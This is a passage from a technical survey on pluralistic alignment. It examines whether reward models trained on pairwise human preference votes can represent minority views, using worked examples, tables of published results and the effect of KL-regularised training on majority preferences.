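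Whether this borrowing is legitimate depends partly on what the probability means. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) argues that it should be a single decision maker's degree of belief about which response they prefer, rather than the share of annotators who prefer it. If so, every vote is evidence about the same question, and it is natural to pool them all. Disagreement within an ensemble then signals possible error, and Formenti and colleagues use it to find comparisons that need more human labels. But under this defence, a scalar reward can no longer be said to represent plural values, because a prediction of 70% would describe one decision maker's uncertainty rather than a 30% minority who disagree.

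## The case for modelling annotators or groups

A reward model can predict the 70/30 vote in the running example perfectly without identifying the people who want C. Some researchers therefore argue that a reward model represents a minority only if it tracks who made which choices. Most of their methods need only a persistent ID that links each annotator's choices, not a name or an ethnicity, but some datasets lack even that. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning from users whose preferences change, notes that Anthropic's HH dataset doesn't identify its users.

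### One person across many choices

Separate score distributions for each response don't record which responses the same people like. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a task that passes through several states. As a simple version, suppose half the population gives states A and B one point each and C none, while the other half gives C one point and A and B none. Each state then has the same distribution, with half the people at 1 and half at 0. But a route through A and B gives two points to one group and none to the other, while a route through B and C gives everybody one point. A model that stores a separate distribution for each state can't tell the fair route from the unfair one.

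Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that this isn't an issue in the usual fine-tuning of language models, because a response's risk depends only on its own distribution. That is true of one response, but people use a chatbot many times. Suppose it answers ten prompts, and each answer disappoints 30% of people. The ten distributions are the same whether those are the same people each time or a new random 30%, but in the first case 30% of people are disappointed by all ten answers, and in the second only about six in a million are.

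The argument requires complete reward functions, but an ensemble trained without annotator identities also has these. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also work without annotator IDs, searching for reward functions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other function satisfies all the same recorded choices and at least one more. They prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group has this property.

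Many other reward functions can also be Pareto-optimal. In the 70/30 example, annotators choose both ways on every pair, so each of the six possible rankings agrees with some annotators on every pair. All six are therefore Pareto-optimal, including four that nobody holds. With annotator IDs, one person's choices on the three pairs would reveal that person's ranking.

### One reward for each group

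Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a separate reward for each group and a policy that serves the worst-off group as well as possible. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. The pooled vote share is the average of the groups' vote shares, weighted by group size. A single reward trained on everyone's choices is fitted to this average, so it differs from the reward fitted to any distinctive group alone.

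The alignment gap is what a group loses as a result. It compares the policy trained on the group's own reward with the policy trained on the pooled reward, and measures how much better the first does by the group's standard. The theorem states that

gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) · ε(1 − η) / D².

ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and D limits the size of the reward's features. L and λ are constants that depend on the policy and the features. The guaranteed gap is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. The proof outline squares the difference between the two rewards, so the factor ε(1 − η) should probably be squared too, which would lower the guaranteed gap for groups that differ only slightly.

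The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule.
- A response's score is a weighted sum of bounded features.
- The data are unlimited, and the single reward can reproduce the pooled vote shares.
- ε and λ are above zero.

The third assumption matters for the defence of a calibrated scalar reward. Better calibration can't close the gap, because the gap remains even if the reward predicts every vote share perfectly.

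But the theorem compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues recommend. The majority has an alignment gap too. The theorem therefore shows that a shared policy serves groups less well than policies made for each of them, but it doesn't show that using several rewards would produce a better shared policy.

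To learn the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for finding hidden clusters:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators.
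4. Repeat from step 2 until the process converges.

The method needs annotator IDs but no demographic labels. The developer then trains one policy. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member.

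Suppose the majority in the running example scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and the minority scores them at −1, 0 and 1. The worst-off group does best when the policy is equally likely to give A and C. The policy can do this by always giving B, or by giving A half the time and C half the time, and the choice between these depends on the penalty for moving away from the initial model. The result doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, and would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population.

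The rule also compares scores between groups, and votes don't determine how to do that. Adding 1 to all the minority's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but makes the minority look better off. The policy would then give A 50 percentage points more often than C, for example 75% of the time versus 25%, instead of giving them equally often. A developer has to decide how to make the groups' scores comparable before identifying the worst-off group.

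The 2024 experiments used simulated preferences. In the small one, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% short ones. When trained on the pooled reward, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write positive reviews but didn't keep them short. When trained with the worst-off rule, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy compromise, because a review can be both.

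The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model. GPT-4 simulated annotators with different instructions. The table shows how often a single pooled reward predicted each group's choices as one group came to outnumber the other. The last column weights the two groups by their sizes in the training data.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average over people |
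|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points, to below chance. Average accuracy across people hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

Chakraborty and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Averaged over three datasets, the policy trained on the 10:1 pooled reward won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The policy trained with the worst-off rule won 57% by both. Its advantage is much smaller over a policy trained on a reward pooled from equal groups, which won 55% and 53%. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points before averaging, although the minority did better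 under the worst-off rule than under the 10:1 pooled reward in all three datasets. In a separate test, the algorithm sorted every simulated annotator into the right group within four rounds, but the groups were equally large, so the test doesn't show that it could find a minority of one annotator in eleven.

### Individual rewards built from shared components

People don't always fall into a few groups. Another design gives each person a reward of their own but builds all of these rewards from the same parts:

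rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y).

Everyone shares the functions φ₁ to φₖ, and only the weights are specific to person i. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) explains how low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) learns the functions and weights together by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of everyone's recorded choices. Adding a new person then requires estimating only k weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. In an ensemble, by contrast, the weights describe the whole population rather than any particular user.

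*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure. One version of the model gives each person an ideal point and predicts that the person will prefer whichever response lies closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of k prototypes. The model uses everybody's choices to learn the prototypes and the distance measure, and each person's own choices to learn that person's weights.

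They prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the excess error for a new user is at most of the order of

√((D² + Dk²)/N) + √(k/m),

where N is the number of people in the training data, m is the number of comparisons from each person and D is the number of features that describe a response. The second term is encouraging, because a small k calls for few comparisons from each newcomer. But the first term is small only if N is much larger than D². With 1,000 features, that means well over a million annotators. The proof also assumes a linear model and randomly drawn responses, so it explains why sharing components helps but doesn't guarantee anything for existing datasets.

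Models built from shared components can fail to represent a person with unusual preferences. The weights in PAL can't be negative and must add up to 1, so every user falls somewhere between the prototypes. If all the training annotators ranked the responses A, B, C, no permitted weights would produce C, B, A. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't generalise to users outside this range. Freedman allows negative weights, which would solve the problem in this example because multiplying a reward by −1 reverses the ranking. Negative weights wouldn't help a person who cares about something that none of the shared functions measures.

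Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the weights with a latent variable z, a list of numbers that describes a user but that nobody observes. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, explain that the model reads several of a user's labelled choices, infers a description of the user from them, and uses it as an extra input to the reward. In the standard form of this technique, an encoder turns the choices into a probability distribution q(z), and training maximises

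E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

E averages over values of z drawn from q. The first part favours descriptions that predict the user's choices. The second penalises the distance between q(z) and p(z), the distribution assumed before seeing any choices. If a user's choices reveal little, q(z) stays close to p(z). The method can therefore serve new users without retraining, but how well it serves them depends on how much their first few choices reveal.

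The evidence for these designs looks strongest when researchers build the disagreement into the data. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices, while a single model trained on everyone's choices predicted 55.4%. An earlier personalised method reached 91.0% for users in its training data but only 55.3% for new users. The test shows that PAL can adapt to new users, but a preference for length is about the simplest one to infer from ten comparisons.

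PAL beat the previous best model on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images, even with one prototype and therefore no personalisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions to annotators and close monitoring made such datasets too uniform.

### Tests on human choices

PRISM is the main public test with real people, about 1,500 of them from some 75 countries. Ryan and colleagues tested personalised reward models on held-out users, 378 from PRISM and 89 who had voted on the public website Chatbot Arena. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used 1,287 PRISM users and 40 annotators from the original Reddit TL;DR data, this time with human votes. They trained on half the users, adapted each model to the other half using a few of each user's choices, and repeated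 this with 20 different splits.

The table gives accuracy for users left out of training. Ryan and colleagues' figures are for a model with eight billion parameters. Group preference optimisation predicts a choice from a person's or group's earlier choices. Cai and colleagues propose meta reward modelling.

| Reward model | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Reddit TL;DR, Cai and colleagues |
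|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley-Terry reward | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Group preference optimisation | 56.5% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| LoRe | not tested | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modelling | not tested | 64.9% | 69.0% |

The pooled reward matched or beat every earlier personalised method on PRISM. The margin in the first column is partly an artefact, because Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled reward on the full, unfiltered data, including some of the test users' other choices. When Cai and colleagues trained the methods on more equal terms, most of the differences shrank to a point or less. *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts a shared reward to each rater, reports 64.0% for its pooled reward on 278 held-out PRISM users, so three separate implementations of the pooled reward gave nearly the same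 figure.

Only meta reward modelling beat the pooled reward by more than a few tenths of a point on both datasets. It models each user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions. Training searches for starting weights that, after a single small adjustment based on a few of a user's choices, predict that user's other choices well. The result in the table uses Skywork V1, the same underlying reward model as most of the other methods. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% and 69.6% with the newer Skywork V2, but part of that gain may come from the better starting model.

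All these comparisons are with a single model trained on individual choices. The pooled baselines in the simulated experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues were also trained on individual choices, although Chen and colleagues trained a language model directly on them instead of training a separate reward model. None of these baselines was trained on majority choices (hard labels) or vote shares (soft labels). But with enough data, training on individual votes has the same optimum as training on soft labels, so the pooled reward was a fair baseline. The tests measured only whether it picked the right response, not whether its probabilities were right.

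A pooled reward can achieve only limited accuracy on such a test. In the running example, it ranks the responses A, B, C and correctly predicts 70% of the votes, all cast by the majority, while a perfect personalised reward would predict every vote. A pooled accuracy of 64% on PRISM therefore leaves room for improvement, but some of the remaining votes may be careless or inconsistent, and a few of a person's choices may not be enough to predict the others.

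PRISM also makes personal tastes hard to isolate. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which proposes another low-rank model, notes that no two users in the original data share a prompt, so people may choose differently because their tastes differ or because they were discussing different things. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalising a model while it generates text, adds that no PRISM user contributes more than 50 items, too few to build a reliable reward for any one person as a standard of comparison.

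Average accuracy can also hide changes for a minority of users. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% for the worst-served 5% of people and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Cai and colleagues therefore report accuracy for the users whom each method served worst. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-served 10% was below chance under every method. Meta reward modelling with Skywork V1 scored 37.9% for the worst-served 10% of new users.

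Much of this may be due to chance. Suppose a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten independent test pairs. The lowest-scoring 10% of users would still average about 37%. A group selected for its low test scores mixes users whose preferences the model predicts poorly with users who scored low by chance.

Training that emphasises hard-to-predict users raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% of users from 37.2% to 37.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between data splits. Learning good starting weights mattered more, since accuracy for the worst-served 10% was 36.1% without it. None of these figures measures accuracy for a particular minority, because the worst-served 10% can be different people for each method.

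### Demographics, small groups and echo chambers

Demographic traits predict people's choices poorly. When Ryan and colleagues gave language-model judges a PRISM user's demographic details, accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the smallest of three judges and 1.3 for the middle one, and fell by 0.5 for the largest. Examples of the user's own earlier choices raised the largest judge's accuracy by 3.4 points. *Drift* also warns that a PRISM user's written profile may not match the preferences the user applied when judging responses.

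Defenders can reply that their methods learn from choices and don't need demographic traits. This answers the objection about accuracy but weakens the claim to represent minorities. A learned group might consist of people who like short answers, while a religious minority is spread over several groups. Unless annotators' religion was recorded, nobody can check how well the model represents that minority. Demographic data may therefore be more useful for testing a reward model than for training it.

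Small groups also supply little data. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a preference dataset spanning several countries, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and having samples too small to train country-specific models. Sharing components reduces the number of choices needed from each person, but those components are learned mostly from the people who supplied most of the data.

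More data can help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so their preferences can be compared on the same prompt. Community Alignment supplied 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil for *PLURAL*'s comparison, even after every prompt that participants hadn't written themselves was removed.

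A developer with a limited budget can also choose whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, let a language model guess most people's choices and spend human labels where the guesses are worst. They give each person a score U, which is 1 minus the mean squared error of the guesses for that person. In one of their settings, the value of an extra label is proportional to

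(expected error removed) × (the person's assigned weight) × (U + 0.5)⁻⁶.

If two people have equal weights and a label would remove the same amount of error for each, the label counts 2.7 times as much for the one scoring 0.6 as for the one scoring 0.8. The method keeps a small, badly served group from losing out just because it adds little to the average.

With this setting and 20% of the comparisons labelled, the trained policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between training only on the language model's guesses and training only on true labels. But the policy experiment used synthetic people. Ding and colleagues also picked the group with extra weight at random, so it had no distinctive views that would make it harder to learn.

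Ryan and colleagues warn that a model personalised to one user may learn to flatter that user, and they cite concerns from research on recommender systems about amplifying extreme views. They recommend showing users what the system has inferred about them and checking responses against strict ethical rules.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the English part of Community Alignment, the response annotators chose was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7% and equally agreeable in the rest. Annotators as a whole therefore had almost no preference for agreement. This is somewhat reassuring, but the pooled figures would look the same if half the annotators consistently liked to be agreed with and the other half consistently disliked it. A personalised reward would then learn to agree with the first half.

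Freedman proposes using personal reward models as a jury, which models individuals without giving each of them a separate chatbot. Each model ranks a set of candidate responses, and an explicit voting rule picks one response for everybody. People can inspect the rule and argue about it, which they can't easily do when training merges everyone's preferences into a single reward. In a demonstration using simulated jurors with values from different centuries, she finds that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can change the result considerably.

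A shared response avoids a separate echo chamber for each user, but it means the 30% in the running example don't get the response they prefer. If 70 jury members rank the responses A, B, C and 30 rank them C, B, A, all four voting rules Freedman considers would choose A, which the 30 rank last.

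## Whether pairwise votes can reveal minority views

A reward model can match every vote share and still be wrong about what the minority wants. In each population in the table, votes split 70/30 for A over B, A over C, and B over C. ABC means that A is ranked first, B second, and C third.

| Population | Want A most | Want B most | Want C most | Rank B last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% ABC, 30% CBA | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
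| 40% ABC, 15% each ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB | 55% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 40% ABC, 30% ACB, 30% BCA | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The top row is the running example, in which the minority wants C. In the bottom row, the minority wants B, and C is nobody's first choice. A developer who wants to offer one alternative to A should offer C to the top population and B to the bottom one, but can't tell from the votes which population is real. Each population has a perfectly calibrated ensemble, with one member for each ranking, and all three ensembles predict the same vote on every pair. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the true vote shares are the same in all three populations.

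These vote shares still imply that at least 40% of people hold the ranking ABC and that between 40% and 70% want A most. B and C could each be the first choice of 0% to 30% of people.

Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations can produce the same votes. But they also suggest using an ensemble to answer each user with the member that best fits the user's declared preference. If the developer has learned the two opposed rankings but the true population is the one in the bottom row, a user who wants B most has to choose between a member that favours A and one that favours C.

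### Stronger assumptions and richer questions

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so it takes five percentages to describe how a population ranks them (the sixth follows because they add up to 100%). Pairwise votes give only three percentages, one for each pair, and the gap grows quickly with the number of responses.

Pairwise votes can reveal minority views when combined with assumptions about how people choose. If a developer knew that the population held only two rankings, they could work out both from the votes in the example, because only a mix of 70% ABC and 30% CBA would fit. But they couldn't confirm that assumption from the votes, since the populations with three and five rankings fit just as well.

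A weaker assumption is that people belong to a few groups, each with its own scores and each following the Bradley-Terry rule. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". For two groups and m responses, there are 2m − 1 unknowns, which are m − 1 score gaps for each group and one group's share of the population. Votes on every pair give m(m − 1)/2 vote shares. Four responses therefore give seven unknowns but only six vote shares, while five give nine unknowns and ten vote shares. Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that two groups are "generically" identifiable from five or more responses if people compare every pair, meaning that the vote shares determine both groups' score gaps and sizes except in a negligible fraction of possible cases. By the same count, three groups would need at least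 seven responses.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person votes once. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights from the other half, every vote splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. One pairwise vote per person therefore can't distinguish a society of two equal and opposite camps from an indifferent one, however many people vote and however many responses they compare.

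Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the responses have values of 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, and half the people give that feature a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry rule, 44% choose each extreme response and 12% choose the middle one, while an indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, under mild conditions, one such choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

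*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that give each response a normal distribution of scores. The scores of different responses can be correlated, so that people who like A can tend to dislike C. With three or more responses, infinitely many sets of means and correlations predict the same pairwise votes, even after the developer fixes the scale. Having people pick the best of three responses provides enough information to determine both the means and the correlations. A distributional reward model trained only on pairwise votes therefore can't learn which responses appeal to the same people. The paper's bound on how much data the best-of-three method needs is too loose for planning, because it includes a factor of at least 6²⁴, or about five billion billion.

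For three responses, an identity that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use shows exactly what the extra question adds:

share ranking ABC = share preferring B to C − share choosing B from all three.

People who prefer B to C hold the ranking ABC, BAC or BCA, and those with either of the last two choose B from all three. The share who hold ABC is therefore the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B from all three, which is 70% − 0% = 70% for the top row of the table and 70% − 30% = 40% for the other two rows. Similar equations give the share of every other ranking, so pairwise votes and one best-of-three question are enough to calculate how many people in a population hold each ranking of three responses, even if the voters are anonymous.

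With more than three responses, asking people to rank three at a time may not be enough to tell populations apart. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) gives an example with four. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Both populations give the same results when asked to rank any three of the responses. Those results don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Linear rewards avoid this problem because the features connect a person's taste on one pair with their taste on another.

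*MoPLEx* also restates an older theorem about groups that follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by assuming that a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Rankings of a set of m responses can fail to identify k groups whenever m ≤ 2k − 1, so rankings of two or three responses can fail to identify two groups. This is consistent with the theorem about five responses, because each vote there also covers only two responses, but the ten pairs share the same five scores. Existing datasets rarely have that overlap, so any information about groups has to come from regularities across prompts.

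Li, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of longer rankings by training a small language model on synthetic data with two to four groups. With pairwise comparisons, the model assigned data to three or four groups no better than random guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable because a single choice gives little information about who made it. But if the groups' scores are independent and people follow them exactly, a model that knew the true groups could assign 58% of choices correctly with three groups, compared with 33% for guessing. The model had therefore failed to learn the groups from pairwise comparisons, but it recovered them from longer rankings.

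Because long human rankings are expensive, *MoPLEx* lengthens short ones. A language model writes extra responses, and the method places them below the ones that people ranked. This improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% over simpler models, on datasets where the groups were scoring criteria or simulated personas. The method would probably help a real minority less. Nobody judges the extra responses, and when the researchers scored them with trained ranking models, nearly a fifth did not fall below the originals. The responses placed at the bottom could include some that only a minority would like.

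### What annotator identities add

An annotator ID can replace a long ranking. In the example with four responses, it is enough to have the same person compare A with B and C with D, and to record that the two answers are linked. IDs also distinguish the populations in the first table. If each person compares A with B and B with C, 30% of people in the top row choose both B over A and C over B, while nobody in the other two rows does.

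Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a more general version of this result. They prove that standard estimation methods can't learn from anonymous votes how much the gap between two responses' rewards varies from person to person. Linking two votes by the same person is enough to estimate it. The estimate starts from

P(the same person chooses A over B twice) − P(a person chooses A over B)².

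The variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing A over B is the probability that a randomly selected person chooses A twice, minus the square of the overall probability of choosing A. If 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, the variance is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. If everybody chooses A 70% of the time, independently each time, it is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. Few people need to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn the joint probability of two answers from the same person using different questions, then predict it for a repeated question.

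Another experiment tested much richer information on chatbot data with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the average reward across the types did. With labels from every type, agreement rose to 93.9%. This is a modest gain for a large increase in labelling, but agreement with the average is a poor measure of how much IDs help a minority, whose ranking may be the reverse of the average.

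### Telling a minority from careless answers

A vote against the majority can also be a mistake. Suppose that 10% of people really prefer B to A, or that everybody prefers A but 10% of answers are careless and go to B. In either case, each new annotator has a 10% chance of voting for B, so panels of four are unanimous for A 66% of the time and include a single vote for B 29% of the time. Even one vote from each of a million annotators would not distinguish the two cases.

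Small panels also add sampling noise, with variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share preferring A and n is the number of votes. If 70% of people prefer A and four vote, the standard error is 23 percentage points. About 24% of such panels vote unanimously for A, 26% split evenly and 8% favour B. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 84 votes.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, October 2026) identifies another possibility. Annotators who see no difference between two responses, or who would rather not answer, often have to choose one anyway. If they choose at random, a 70/30 vote can come from a population in which nobody prefers B. The table shows three explanations of the same vote.

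| What lies behind a 70/30 vote | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with their first answer | Choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everybody chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Anonymous forced choices reveal only the 42%. Asking the same people again fills in the next column, and offering a "no preference" option fills in the last. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by τ, the variance between people's average votes when a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. They prove that

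disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2.

For a 70/30 vote, τ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84. The table's three rows have values of 0.84, 0 and 0.24.

A synthetic test simulated questions on which the right step was to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer, or ask for more information. The anonymous votes looked the same in all three cases, and a rule based only on them did little better than chance. Repeated votes showed when to personalise, and abstentions showed when to ask for more information. Only the two together reliably separated all three cases. The test used 512 anonymous votes per question, far more than the handful in existing datasets, and the worst-case guarantee requires even more. Being 95% sure about a single pair takes about 61,000 anonymous votes and 15,000 repeated ones when τ and the share without a preference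 are each 0.1 from the decision threshold. A developer could much more cheaply repeat a sample of pairs to estimate the average τ for a dataset, but that wouldn't show which pairs divide people.

Repeated votes also have limits as evidence. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are, and τ comes out too high. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way each time also votes consistently. The test used only synthetic data, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement in human preference data is persistent.

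Hate speech labels provide some indirect evidence. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that explained their choice. In 43% of the test posts that divided annotators, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. When two annotators chose different labels for one of these posts, the words they highlighted overlapped by 59% on average, about the same as when they chose the same label (57%), and some pairs with different labels highlighted exactly the same words.

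This makes it unlikely that most of the disagreement came from people who hadn't read the post properly. But the annotators' judgements may still have been unstable, because someone unsure where offence becomes hatred might highlight the same words the next day and choose a different label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

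### How little the average error registers a minority

Average calibration error is a weak test of whether a model represents minority views, even when the votes are perfectly reliable. Suppose a share q of the population disagrees with everyone else on every pair. A model that leaves out this minority predicts 100% for the majority's choice when the true share is 1 − q, so its squared error is q². The table compares this error with the sampling noise from four votes per pair.

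| Size of the minority | Error from ignoring it | Noise from four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.0525 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0119 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

The noise is the same for every model, so a developer who compared two models on a few hundred pairs could still detect a penalty of 0.01. The greater problem is that other changes can easily outweigh that penalty. In the autorater experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, temperature scaling alone lowered Gemma's error by 0.032, about three times the penalty for ignoring 10% of the population completely. A developer who chooses the model with the lowest error may therefore choose one that is better calibrated overall but no longer represents the minority's views.

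If the minority disagrees with the majority on only a fraction f of pairs, the penalty falls to f·q². A model can also miss several small minorities at once. Suppose ten groups each make up 3% of the population, and each disagrees with everybody else on a different tenth of the pairs. The total penalty for ignoring all ten is only 0.0009, although together they make up 30% of the population.

The penalty is small partly because the error is squared. With absolute error, the penalty would be q instead of q², so it would be 0.1 for ignoring 10% of people. Logarithmic loss penalises near-certainty more heavily. When the true share is 90%, predictions of 99% and 80% have similar squared errors (0.008 and 0.010), but the excess logarithmic loss is about four times as high for 99% as for 80%. Halpern and colleagues mention both alternatives but use squared error because it is easier to analyse.

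### Better measures

If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can measure the error separately for each group, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with simulated annotators. This is informative for a small group only if the group supplies enough votes. With 200 independent votes from a group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test can detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small change.

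If nobody recorded the groups, the developer can look at contested items instead. Muhumuza and colleagues did this for three classifiers trained on HateXplain. The last column shows each model's average confidence in its wrong answers on posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

| Training | Accuracy, all posts | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, divided posts | Confidence when wrong |
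|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| A separate output for each annotator, then averaged | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Accuracy drops by 22 to 28 points on divided posts, which the overall figure hides. The paper takes this as a sign that models fail where values differ, but much of the drop could arise without any failure. Accuracy is measured as agreement with the majority of three annotators, and a panel that splits two to one often sides with the label that is less popular in the population. Suppose every post divided the population 60/40 between two labels. A model that always chose the more popular label would agree with 77% of the unanimous panels and only 60% of the divided ones. The confidence figures are better evidence of failure, because they show that training on majority labels made the model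 more confident in its wrong answers.

The same effect can distort a test of vote shares. If every pair splits the population 70/30, then 26% of four-person panels will split evenly by chance. On those pairs, a perfect model predicts 70% where the panel's vote is 50%, so it appears to be wrong by 20 points. A developer can avoid this by using some annotators' votes to select the contested pairs and others' votes to measure the error.

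Neither measure can distinguish the populations in the first table if it uses only anonymous pairwise votes. Asking people for their first choice from more than two options can distinguish them. If the true population is the one in the middle row and the ensemble contains the two opposed rankings, the calibration error is zero, but the ensemble predicts first choices of 70% A, 0% B and 30% C, while the true shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. Halpern and colleagues would like an ensemble to match first choices on sets of any reasonable size, but they recognise that pairwise data can't guarantee this.

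First choices can also fail to reveal differences between populations. In both of the four-response populations from *MoPLEx*, half the people choose A from the full set and half choose B, and the share choosing each response also matches on every smaller set. A test that links each person's choices would distinguish the two populations. In the one Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use, the model receives a person's ranking of four items and predicts which of two others the person has judged they prefer.

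## Whether a more faithful reward yields a more representative policy

Even if a reward model passed all these tests, people would see only the policy's responses. Training can turn an accurate prediction of a 70/30 vote into a policy that gives the majority's response almost every time. How strongly the policy favors the majority's response depends on the penalty for diverging from the starting model and on how the developer uses the rewards.

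### How training sharpens a vote

Developers usually look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so the odds between two responses are

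π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

When people split 70/30 between two responses, a calibrated Bradley-Terry reward is higher for the majority's response by 0.847, the natural logarithm of 7/3. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the policy's odds of giving the majority's response are 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. The policy therefore matches the 70/30 split at β = 1 and exaggerates the majority's share at any lower value. The table shows how often the policy gives the majority's response.

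| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
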